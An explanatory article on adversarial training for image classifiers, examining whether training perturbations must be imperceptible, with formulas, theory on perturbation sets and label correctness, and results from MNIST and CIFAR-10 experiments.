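# Do the perturbations used in adversarial training need to be imperceptible?

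## How adversarial training works and where imperceptibility enters

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to mislead. During training, an algorithm alters each input to make the model do badly on it, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. The alteration is called a perturbation. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which assign a label such as "panda" or "stop sign" to a picture, after finding that a perturbation too faint for a person to see could make a good classifier choose the wrong label. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model errs, although a person's answer would stay the same.

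Because of that history, many descriptions treat invisibility as part of the definition of an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces adversarial examples with pairs of images that look identical to people. Whether adversarial training needs invisible changes is a separate question, because no person looks at the training images.

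### The training loop

An ordinary classifier learns from pairs of an input x and its correct label y. A loss function L turns the model's answer into a number that is large when the answer is wrong or unsure, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights θ (the internal numbers that determine its answers) to lower the loss. Adversarial training adds a search before each adjustment. Given a photo labelled "frog", the program searches a permitted range of alterations for one that raises the current loss. It updates the weights using the altered photo, still labelled "frog", and then discards the altered photo. The weights will have changed by the next time the original photo comes up, so the program runs a new search.

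The permitted alterations make up the perturbation set S. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole procedure into one formula. For a training set of N labelled inputs it amounts to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

The formula reads from the inside out. The maximum picks the perturbation δ that gives the current model the highest loss. The sum, divided by N, averages that loss over the training set, and the minimum selects the weights that make the average as low as possible. The label yᵢ is still that of the unaltered input xᵢ. Human eyesight can affect the formula only through the choice of S.

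For images, S usually contains every version in which no colour value changes by more than a limit, epsilon (ε). Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on that scale. A value of 200 can end up anywhere from 192 to 208. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how programs clip the result to the valid range, so a value of 252 can fall to 244 but rise only to 255.

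The quickest search takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it slightly would increase the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves each value by the full ε in that direction, so with ε = 8, a value of 200 becomes 208 or 192.

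Small changes to each input can do damage because there are so many inputs. If a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m, then shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos, has 3,072 colour values, so at ε = 8/255 the sum changes by about 96m, even though no value changes by more than about 3% of its range. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in this way. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and training on it helps little. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their ordinary network misread 89.4% of FGSM examples, and a network trained on random shifts of plus or minus ε still misread 86.2%. A larger network trained adversarially misread 17.9%.

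Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches more thoroughly, in small steps of size α:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any point outside the perturbation set back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2, with ε at 8 and a random starting point. Suppose our pixel starts at 197 and the gradient keeps pointing upward. The first five steps take it to 199, 201, 203, 205 and 207. The sixth takes it to 209, and projection returns it to 208, where it stays. Because the program recomputes the gradient at every step, the sign often flips and the pixel ends inside the range. The trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a twenty-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture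 reached 95.2% on unaltered images.

Adversarial training produces too many images for a person to check. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a hundred passes through them (epochs) produce 5 million altered images. With ten search steps for each, the program also generates 50 million intermediate images. Viewing only the 5 million training images, at one per second without stopping, would take 58 days.

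### Small, imperceptible, label-preserving, valid

Writing on the subject often confuses four properties. A perturbation is small when the distance between the original and altered inputs stays under ε, using whatever distance measure the researcher has chosen. It is imperceptible when a person cannot tell the two inputs apart, and label-preserving when a person gives both the same label, even if the change is visible. An altered input is valid if it could occur in real use, as a readable sentence or a working program could. Faint noise on a photo of a panda has all four properties, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse, but other changes have only some of them.

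Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers shaped to look like graffiti on a real stop sign. Any driver can see the stickers and still read "stop". In every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car, their classifier mislabeled the sign as the one they had targeted. Making the change imperceptible would have hindered this attack, because a change too faint for the eye may also be too faint for the camera.

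An edit that changes which digit a person sees can have a smaller Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) than noise that doesn't. For example, closing the two gaps on the left of a handwritten 3 turns it into an 8. If this changes thirty of an MNIST image's 784 pixels from white to black, on a scale from 0 to 1, the edit's length is about 5.5. The FGSM noise that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST digits shifts each pixel by up to 0.25, which gives a length of up to 7, and people still read those digits easily.

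A change can also be hard to notice even when it is large by the usual distance measures. Hardly anyone will notice if a whole photo is shifted sideways by one pixel, but the measured distance is large because nearly every pixel now holds its neighbour's value. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give this example in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They add that whether a change is noticeable depends on how long the observer may look and whether he has a reason to look for differences. A single ε therefore cannot determine whether a change is noticeable.

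Text provides the clearest examples of perturbations that can have the other properties without being valid. A language model represents each word as a vector of numbers called an embedding, and a slightly shifted vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained on such vectors. Because an attacker could not type one, they proposed the method only to make the classifier more accurate on ordinary text and said explicitly that it was not a defence.

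### How the condition entered, 2013–2017

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that named adversarial examples, reported imperceptibility as a finding and did not impose it as a requirement. Its method searched, with no limit on size, for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. In 64 photos altered to fool the image network AlexNet, the change averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255. A change nobody can see does not normally alter what a picture shows, so the new label had to be the network's error, and no person needed to check the altered photo.

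The same paper describes an early form of adversarial training that used a pool of altered examples, which the program kept refreshing. This training improved a digit classifier only when the researchers perturbed the outputs of the network's layers, which are lists of numbers rather than pictures a person could inspect.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues set a limit in advance, ε, on the size of the change. They justified it by the precision of the data, arguing that a classifier should not react to differences too small for an 8-bit image to store. This reasoning covers the change to their panda image but not the changes to their digits, where a shift of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from white to black. For the digits they gave another reason, unrelated to invisibility, which is that people can still read them.

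Later work tended to treat ε as controlling how visible the change is. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software package of attacks, describes a trade-off in which a larger ε misleads the model more often but makes the change easier for a person to detect. Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that for images they choose S to capture "perceptual similarity". They approximated this by letting each colour value change by up to ε in either direction, and left better measures to future research. Researchers have since tried distances such as LPIPS, which is computed from a neural network's internal activations. For images of digits, Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 0.3, which was larger than Goodfellow's.

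"Imperceptible" became part of the definition even though the leading experiments on digits already allowed perceptible perturbations. Surveys have mostly accepted this inconsistency. For example, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) lists imperceptibility as a typical property of adversarial examples, but says researchers can relax it to allow visible but inconspicuous changes.

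### Whether it belongs there

Gilmer and colleagues approached the question from security and asked what real attackers need. They sorted attackers by what they may submit, from the tightest rule to the loosest:

- a given input with a change that no human could detect;
- a given input with any change that leaves its content intact;
- any input that looks real to a human;
- any input that carries a required content, such as an advertisement or working malware;
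- anything at all.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling case in which an attacker needs an undetectable change, though well over fifty recent defence papers used rules that best fit that kind of attack. It did find cases for four other kinds of attack. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers want the stream to get through. A voice command hidden in a television advertisement only has to sound innocent. Spammers write their messages from scratch, and a phone thief can hold anything in front of the phone's camera. The paper grants that a less noticeable attack is worth more to an attacker, who can deny it more easily or use it for longer. But the easiest way to defeat a stop sign, for example, is to knock it over, and an attacker who can't make an invisible change will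 use a visible one.

An attacker may not need a perturbation. He can submit unaltered images until the model misclassifies one, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training makes this attack easier in the CIFAR-10 figures above, where it raises the error rate on unaltered images from 4.8% to 12.7%.

The 2018 paper found no scenario that required imperceptible perturbations, but it acknowledges that this is weak evidence that none exists. Its experiment is more informative. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had withstood every attack inside its own perturbation set, but its accuracy fell to zero against an attack that could change background pixels without limit, but not the digit itself. The digits stayed legible. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries. This is one defence on one easy dataset,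 but it clearly shows that robustness to changes within ε did not extend to plainly visible changes that leave the label the same.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagreed. In his view, security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them, and FGSM finds them very reliably. He also defended work on small perturbations as basic research that may later improve security.

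Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, went further, in what he calls a personal take. A system should be robust whether or not the change is visible. To the reply that someone would notice a visible change and report it, he answers that nobody is watching: a service that checks millions of faces exists so that no person has to. He also quotes Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, who had objected that a definition requiring invisibility would make adversarial examples for humans impossible, since to change a person's answer is to change what the person perceives. Borji's own definition drops distance altogether. Write g(x) for the true label and f(x) for the model's answer; an altered input x′ is adversarial when

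$$g(x') = g(x)\quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \neq g(x).$$

As a standard for testing this seems right to me-free readers of either camp, but it presupposes someone who knows g(x′).

The definition suits a test, where people can look at each altered input and supply its true label, but not the training loop, where people can't do this for each of the 5 million altered images.

In an attack, an imperceptible perturbation helps avoid notice, so a guard or driver who might otherwise step in sees nothing odd. Nobody has to be deceived during training, so arguments about realistic attackers don't determine what the training images should look like.

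Training does need a correct label. The loop copies y from the original onto the altered image, a step Goodfellow and colleagues described as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. If a person cannot tell the altered frog from the original, they would call both a frog, so the copied label is as accurate as the original. But the label can be just as accurate when the change is obvious, as with the noisy digits that anyone can read, so imperceptibility is sufficient to keep the label correct but not necessary.

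When the perturbation limit ε is large, keeping within it doesn't guarantee that an image still matches its label. Mądry and colleagues point out that if each pixel may change by more than half its range, the search for a perturbation can turn any image into a uniform grey. Training would then label the same grey square as a 3 in one example and a 7 in another, and no choice of weights could classify both correctly.

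## Theory: what the training perturbations must satisfy

Adversarial training must keep its copied labels correct and also prepare the model for changes it will face later. The usual argument that it will do so is based on comparing the set of perturbations the program searches in training with the set an attacker searches in a test.

### The covering argument

Write S(x) for all the altered versions of an input x that training may choose from, and T(x) for all those that an attacker may choose from. Suppose that T(x) lies inside S(x) for every x. Then the attacker's worst choice was also open to the training search, and the highest loss in S(x) is at least as high as the highest loss in T(x):

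$$\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\ \ge\ \max_{x'\in T(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\qquad\text{whenever } T(x)\subseteq S(x)$$

The inequality still holds after averaging over inputs, so a model's average worst-case loss over T is no higher than its average over S. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call this case learning with a "foreseen adversary". They require only that a perturbation set contain the unaltered input. None of their definitions or proofs uses imperceptibility, although they introduce adversarial examples as imperceptible.

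The argument first requires the set of training perturbations to cover those used at test time. A set that lets every colour value change by up to 8 steps covers a test that changes them by up to 4, but not a black square pasted on a bright photo, because the pixels under the square change by far more than 8 steps. A set of only imperceptible changes can't cover any visible one.

The inner search must also come close to the true maximum. PGD can stop at a local maximum, so the loss it finds may be well below the highest loss in the set. If the search finds a loss of 0.2 where the true maximum is 3, the average training loss can look reassuringly low, but an attacker may still find the input with a loss of 3. This can happen whether the perturbations are faint or visible.

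Then the result has to carry over to new inputs. Training measures loss on the inputs in the training set, while the model's users care about inputs it has never met. Dai and colleagues split the total gap into two parts, where a hat marks an average over the training inputs and its absence an average over everything the data source could produce:

$$L_T-\hat L_S=(L_T-L_S)+(L_S-\hat L_S)$$

Under coverage, the first bracket is zero or negative. The second can still be large if the training set is small.

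Finally, the label y must be correct for every input in S. A low loss means that the model still predicts y, which is good only if a person would also choose y. The inequality still holds when some labels are wrong, since a model that predicts y everywhere in S also predicts y everywhere in T. But the model then learns wrong answers for the inputs in S whose correct label is not y. And where the sets of two differently labelled inputs overlap, the shared inputs get two conflicting labels, like the grey square labelled both 3 and 7.

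Imperceptibility is not among these conditions, though it is one way to meet the last, correct labels. It doesn't improve the search or supply more data, and imperceptible training perturbations can't cover visible changes at test time.

### An example with two features

Suppose each input has two numerical features and a label y, which is +1 or −1. Feature 1 equals y, and a person judges the label by its sign. Feature 2 equals 0.1y, and the person ignores it. The unaltered inputs are then (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and a classifier can reach perfect clean accuracy using the sign of either feature.

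If the search can move both features by up to 0.3, a positive input's feature 1 lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and its feature 2 between −0.2 and 0.4. A classifier that uses feature 1 is still always right, but one that uses feature 2 fails on every input, because a shift of 0.3 turns 0.1 into −0.2. Adversarial training therefore favours the feature that people use. This holds whether or not a person can see that feature 1 has dropped from 1 to 0.7, because its sign is the same.

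With a limit of 1.2, feature 1 of a positive input can fall to −0.2, and feature 1 of a negative input can rise to 0.2, so the two sets of perturbed inputs overlap. The point (0.1, 0), for example, belongs to both, so training may present it once with the label +1 and once with −1, although a person would label it +1. Any answer a classifier gives there contradicts one of the copied labels, and if the two classes are equally common, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 50%.

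If feature 1 is fixed and feature 2 can move by up to 5, fifty times its original size, a positive input's feature 2 can end up anywhere from −4.9 to 5.1. Although this is by far the largest of the three changes, the person's answer stays the same, so the labels remain correct. The two sets never meet, and the classifier that reads feature 1 is still always right. But this training prepares a classifier only for tests that move feature 2. A classifier that answers +1 when feature 1 exceeds 0.9, and −1 otherwise, gets every training input right but fails when a test moves feature 1 from 1 to 0.7.

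### When the set contains label-changing inputs

Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels people rely on in a photo, so researchers usually limit the distance from the original instead. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined what goes wrong when that limit lets in label-changing perturbations. They distinguish two kinds of error. In a sensitivity error, a small change that ought not to matter alters the model's answer. In an invariance error, a small change alters the person's answer and the model doesn't react. If f(x) is the model's answer and O(x) the person's, an altered input x* within distance ε of a correctly classified x is

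$$\text{a sensitivity error if } f(x^*)\neq f(x),\qquad \text{an invariance error if } f(x^*)=f(x)\ \text{and}\ O(x^*)\neq O(x).$$

For an invariance error, x* must also belong to some recognisable class, so a digit smeared into nonsense doesn't count. The definition of a sensitivity error assumes that no change within ε alters the person's answer.

Their tradeoff follows from how distances relate to labels. They call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images that share its label than to any image that does not. Ordinary pixel distances are not aligned for either photos or digits. In one of their illustrations, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, the same as adding random noise that leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise.

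Take an image x, and let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different label. If the distance is misaligned at x, some other image with the same label lies farther from x than ε*. Training with ε below ε* does not cover that image, so the model may get it wrong, which is a sensitivity error. Training with ε above ε* covers the nearest image with a different label, and a model that is robust to every change up to size ε must get that image wrong, which is an invariance error.

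A better distance would ease the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfectly aligned one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every new image correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. The proof doesn't rule out particular perturbation sets that people know to be harmless, such as slight rotations of a digit. In the two-feature example, moving only feature 2 is a set of this kind.

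#### The human labelling experiment

To test whether real defences make invariance errors, Tramèr and colleagues needed small changes that alter what people see. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved robustness to large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, a program slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits and looked for a version close to the test digit. It then altered the test digit toward that version in one of two ways. The first changed as few pixels as possible, by splitting the difference between the two images into clusters and keeping only those needed to produce the new digit. The second moved every pixel toward the target image as far as a limit of 0.3 or 0.4 allowed, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an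 image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit. All the labellers gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits. When the few-pixel method changed a label, it typically altered only 25 of the image's 784 pixels.

The researchers then compared the networks' answers with the people's, using only the digits whose label had changed:

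| How the program altered the digits | Digits to which people gave a new label | Ordinary network agrees with people | Network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

Only the changes of up to ε = 0.3 were within the limit that the adversarially trained network was trained to handle. On those digits, it never gave the new label that people had chosen. Yet its robust accuracy at that limit was 92% on the usual test, which scores answers against the label copied from the original digit. The percentages for ε = 0.3 are based on only about twenty digits, and the ordinary network also did badly on them. But on all three kinds of altered digit, the ordinary network agreed with people more often than any of the five defended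 networks did.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with limits from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger limits agreed with people less often on the label-changing digits, and even those with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. The networks were robust only to changes up to about the training limit, but training increased invariance errors on larger changes too. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% under PGD at 0.3, yet it made more invariance errors than an undefended network on changes of 0.3 and above.

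A weak search can't explain these results, because one of the networks came with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move its answer away from the original label. On the 100 digits that the program altered by up to 0.4, this network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the human labellers 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. People had given a new label to 88% of the hand-altered digits, so 12% agreement is consistent with a network that almost never changed its answer. The proof is correct, but it covers only whether the network keeps the original label, which is often wrong at this ε.

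#### Why the error doesn't show in ordinary tests

All the networks in the comparison classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly, and the certified network stayed robust on new test digits. These results are puzzling if the certified network had learned something false. In the two-feature example, no classifier was robust to perturbations of up to 1.2, so the damage would have been obvious in training.

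If feature 2 equals 5y instead of 0.1y, a perturbation limit of 1.2 keeps it at or above 3.8 for positive inputs and at or below −3.8 for negative inputs. A classifier that uses only feature 2 then has perfect robust accuracy, even though the search can flip the sign of feature 1, which decides the person's answer. Tramèr and colleagues call such a feature overly robust because it still predicts the dataset label under perturbations that change the label a person would give.

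They suggest that cleaning up a dataset creates these features. MNIST's digits are centred and straightened, with pixels close to pure black or white, so the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fair guide to whether a digit is an 8. Changing each pixel by up to 0.4 can't affect that count, since black rises only to 0.4 and white falls only to 0.6. But people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels, and the count would presumably be of little use for less tidy images.

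In their formal model, the person reads the sign of feature 1, which is +0.5 or −0.5, so any change larger than 0.5 can flip the person's label. Feature 2 is +1 or −1. It matches the label only slightly more than half the time among all possible inputs, but with probability at least 1 − α/2 in the cleaned dataset, where α is small. Measured against the dataset's labels, a classifier that reads only feature 2 keeps that accuracy under every change of up to 0.99. But for each input, some change within the same limit makes the classifier disagree with the person.

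This suggests that restoring the variety the cleaning removed would be a partial remedy. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an adversary that first rotated and shifted each digit slightly and then added noise within ε. High robust accuracy at large ε became harder to reach, as expected if the set contains digits whose copied labels are wrong. The networks agreed with people more often on the label-changing digits, but those trained at large ε still did worse than an undefended network.

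The experiment violates the condition on labels but does not affect the rest of the covering argument. Its main limitation is that it uses MNIST, where the limits are very large compared with those for colour photos. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and note that some defences for that dataset are designed for changes of 32/255. The common limit of 8/255 is well below both, so a label copied from the original image is much more likely to be correct there. Larger limits also reduce accuracy, which the training experiments on images measure directly.

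### When the labels are right but the data are few

A visible perturbation can leave every label correct and still harm training. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) studied what they call directed attacks, which remove some of the information about the class without changing the class. Examples are a black square over part of an object, motion blur on a flying bird, or a shadow across it. In the two-feature example, a directed attack would push feature 1 toward zero but not past it.

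Their theorem concerns a case in which the other conditions hold: training can use the same perturbation set as the test, the program finds the worst perturbation exactly, and no label is false. Feature 1 is +r/2 or −r/2, depending on the label. All the other features are noise with standard deviation σ, unrelated to the label. A perturbation changes only feature 1, by up to ε_tr in training and ε_te in the test. Both limits are smaller than r/2, so a classifier that read only feature 1 would never make a mistake.

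Training doesn't find that classifier if there are fewer training inputs than noise features. With so few inputs, some combination of noise features separates the two classes by pure chance, with a gap (the margin) of γ on either side of the boundary. The training algorithm settles on the classifier that keeps the training inputs as far as possible from its boundary, and this one uses both sources. It weights feature 1 and the chance combination in the ratio of r − 2ε_tr to 2γ. Each perturbation pushes feature 1 toward the boundary and makes it look less useful, so the classifier shifts weight onto the noise. On new inputs the noise no longer matches the labels, and the robust error is

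$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{te}})}{\sigma\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. As ε_tr grows, the fraction shrinks and the error rises toward 50%.

In one of their simulated settings, r is 12, σ is 1, the test perturbation is 4, and there are 50 training inputs with 1,000 features each, which makes the margin γ about 4.5. The formula gives a robust error below 1% for ordinary training and nearly 19% for adversarial training with ε_tr = 4. It contains no threshold for when a change becomes visible, and the error rises with ε_tr, starting from the smallest values.

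Clarysse and colleagues found a similar effect in neural networks. They trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each class, and let the attacker place a black square of 2 × 2 pixels anywhere in the image. People can still classify the masked images easily. Adversarial training raised the robust error of all four network designs they compared by 2 to 8 percentage points. For VGG11, it rose from 55% to 63%.

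A model fails under attack either because it was already wrong or because the attack changes its answer, so the robust error is at most the ordinary error plus the share of answers the attack can change. For VGG11, adversarial training lowered that share from 43% to 34% but raised the ordinary error from 40% to 48%. A more thorough search during training made the robust error worse, although we would expect the opposite from the covering argument. The square hid the useful part of the picture more often when the search was better.

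On pictures of birds pasted onto random backgrounds, where the attacker could brighten or darken the bird, adversarial training led to higher robust error than ordinary training with fewer than about 200 training images, and lower robust error with more. Stopping the training early, a common precaution against overfitting, reduced the difference but did not remove it. With 20 images, the robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training.

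The condition that fails here is generalization from training inputs to new ones. The proof covers linear classifiers on noise-free labels, with fewer inputs than features, and in the experiments with networks, harm appeared only when the training set was small. The damage comes from perturbations that weaken the evidence for the class, not from visibility alone. A large, obvious change to an irrelevant feature, like the shift of 5 in feature 2, doesn't weaken that evidence.

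### When the test goes beyond the training set

An attacker may also use changes that training left out. Dai and colleagues study the case in which T contains everything in S and more. The covering inequality is then reversed, and they ask how much higher the loss over T can be than the loss over S.

Their answer treats a classifier as two parts, a feature extractor h that turns the input into a list of numbers, and a final step that turns those numbers into an answer. They define the variation of h over a perturbation set as the greatest distance between the features of any two altered versions of the same input, averaged over inputs:

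$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}\,\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_T-L_S\le c\,V(h,T)$$

The constant c limits how fast the loss can change as the features change. The result follows because the worst inputs in T and S both lie in T, so their features differ by at most the variation, and their losses differ by at most c times that distance.

A sharper version of the bound replaces the variation with the largest distance between an altered input in T and its nearest neighbor in S, measured by the network's features. This distance is zero if S and T are the same. Under this bound, training on one kind of change can help against another if the network's features place the two close together, regardless of how different they look to a person.

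Someone training a model doesn't know T and can measure variation only over S, so to use the bound they need a rule that limits the variation over T given the variation over S. Dai and colleagues prove that such a rule exists for linear feature extractors when the sets are defined by standard pixel distances and an additional condition holds. In general, such a rule may not exist. If S contains only the unaltered input, as in ordinary training, the variation over S is zero for every model and gives no information about T. The two-feature example has the same problem when the perturbations in S shift only feature 2. An extractor that copies feature 1 then has no variation over S, however large the permitted shift, but it varies when a test shifts feature 1.

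The bound suggests adding a penalty to the training loss for variation over S. Dai and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a network trained at 8/255. They tested the network against several attacks beyond the perturbations used in training, including larger pixel changes and slight warping of the image. Union accuracy, the share of images the network got right under every attack, rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%.

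The bound is a loose predictor of the loss. When the limit doubled to 16/255, the predicted loss for a network without the penalty was 12.85, and the measured loss was 2.44. With the penalty, the values were closer, at 3.64 predicted and 1.76 measured. These predictions use a rule that the researchers estimated from trained networks, because no such rule has been proved for nonlinear networks. For two networks trained on changes of limited Euclidean length, the predicted loss was slightly below the measured loss, which can't happen with a true upper bound.

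The bound relaxes the coverage requirement but still relies on the copied label, now for every input in the larger set T. If T contains inputs whose true label has changed, a small gap between the two losses means that the model's predictions don't reflect those changes either, which Tramèr and colleagues define as an invariance error.

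## Experiments that train on larger perturbations

The most direct way to prepare a model for larger changes is to raise ε in training and change nothing else. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. With each of several methods, they trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, once at the usual limit of 8/255 and once at 16/255. They consider changes of up to 8/255 invisible on these photos. At 16/255, some altered images still look untouched, while others begin to look like a different object.

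### Doubling the limit

The networks were tested against two attacks, GAMA and Square. GAMA follows the gradient, as PGD does, and is among the strongest attacks of that kind. Square tries random changes without using the gradient. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Training method | Training limit | Clean accuracy | GAMA at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
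|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 49.03 | 15.77 | 26.47 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.66 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.63 | 19.27 | 27.82 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.64 | 10.10 | 18.87 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 50.06 | 19.66 | 28.51 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.85 | 15.92 | 24.16 |

With PGD training, the larger limit raised accuracy by 11 points under GAMA at 16/255 and lowered it by 16 points on unaltered images. TRADES did worse on every measure with the larger limit, including against attacks at 16/255, where it should have helped. TRADES adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the original and altered versions, so it doesn't train directly on the copied label. AWP, which also did worse on every measure, is TRADES with an extra step. Before each update, it shifts the network's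 weights in a direction that raises the loss, so that training favours weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly.

All three methods scored lower at 8/255 after training at 16/255, although the larger perturbation set contains the smaller one. This is compatible with the covering argument, which guarantees only that the loss at 8/255 is no higher than the loss at 16/255. If the loss at 16/255 remains high after training, the loss at 8/255 can also be high.

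### Wrong labels or failed optimisation

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the labels. In their example, PGD alters a photo of a frog until it looks partly like a deer, but training still uses the label "frog". TRADES has the same problem, because its penalty pushes the model to make the same prediction for the deer-like image as for the original.

An earlier experiment suggests that labels are only part of the explanation. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that at large ε (above about 0.35 on MNIST) the loss hardly falls even on the training images. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate or the PGD settings made little difference. But when they started from the weights of a network already trained adversarially at a smaller ε, 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the loss fell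 within five passes through the data. Starting from an ordinarily trained network didn't help.

The successful and unsuccessful runs used the same photos, limit and copied labels, so wrong labels can't explain why only some runs succeeded. To look for the cause, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. For a random start and a large ε, the curve was no longer convex, so an algorithm that always moves downhill may never reach the low-loss weights. From the robust start, the curve was close to convex.

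On MNIST, starting from a network already trained on smaller perturbations nearly solved the optimisation problem, by the researchers' measure. A network trained at 0.3 and then at 0.4 kept 98% clean accuracy and reached 90% under PGD at 0.4, compared with 15% for a network trained only at 0.3. But that score assumes that the original label is still correct for each perturbed image, and the labelling experiment by Tramèr and colleagues showed that changes of this size can make it wrong. Training can therefore score well while teaching the network wrong labels.

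At a perturbation limit of 0.5, a network appeared to reach 80% robust accuracy, which should be impossible because an attacker can turn every image grey within that limit. A PGD attack with 1,000 smaller steps lowered the accuracy to 30%, and one that used the gradient itself instead of its sign lowered it to between 14% and 20%. The attack used in training had been too weak to find the perturbed images that fool the network.

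Starting from a network trained on smaller perturbations helped less on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 and then at 16/255 reached 75% clean accuracy and 32% accuracy under PGD at 16/255, compared with 87% and 18% for the network trained only at 8/255. Moving to 32/255 reduced clean accuracy to 33%. The extra training lasted only five passes, so a longer run might have helped, but Addepalli and colleagues find that at 32/255 many altered photos show a different object.

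Shaeiri and colleagues also worked out what a perfect learner could achieve on two idealised kinds of data. If every feature takes one of two values, like a black or white pixel, a limit below half the distance between those values costs nothing, and at half the distance accuracy drops to chance. If the inputs of each class instead form a bell-shaped cloud of width σ, with centres a distance D apart, and the attacker may move an input by a Euclidean distance of ε, the lowest possible robust error is

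$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2\varepsilon-D}{2\sigma}\right)$$

With D = 4σ, the error rises from 2% at ε = 0 to 16% at ε = σ and 50% at ε = 2σ. No optimiser can avoid this increase, which begins with the smallest perturbation. MNIST resembles the two-valued case. Colour photos have many intermediate values, so they are presumably closer to the clouds, although neither model describes real photos well.

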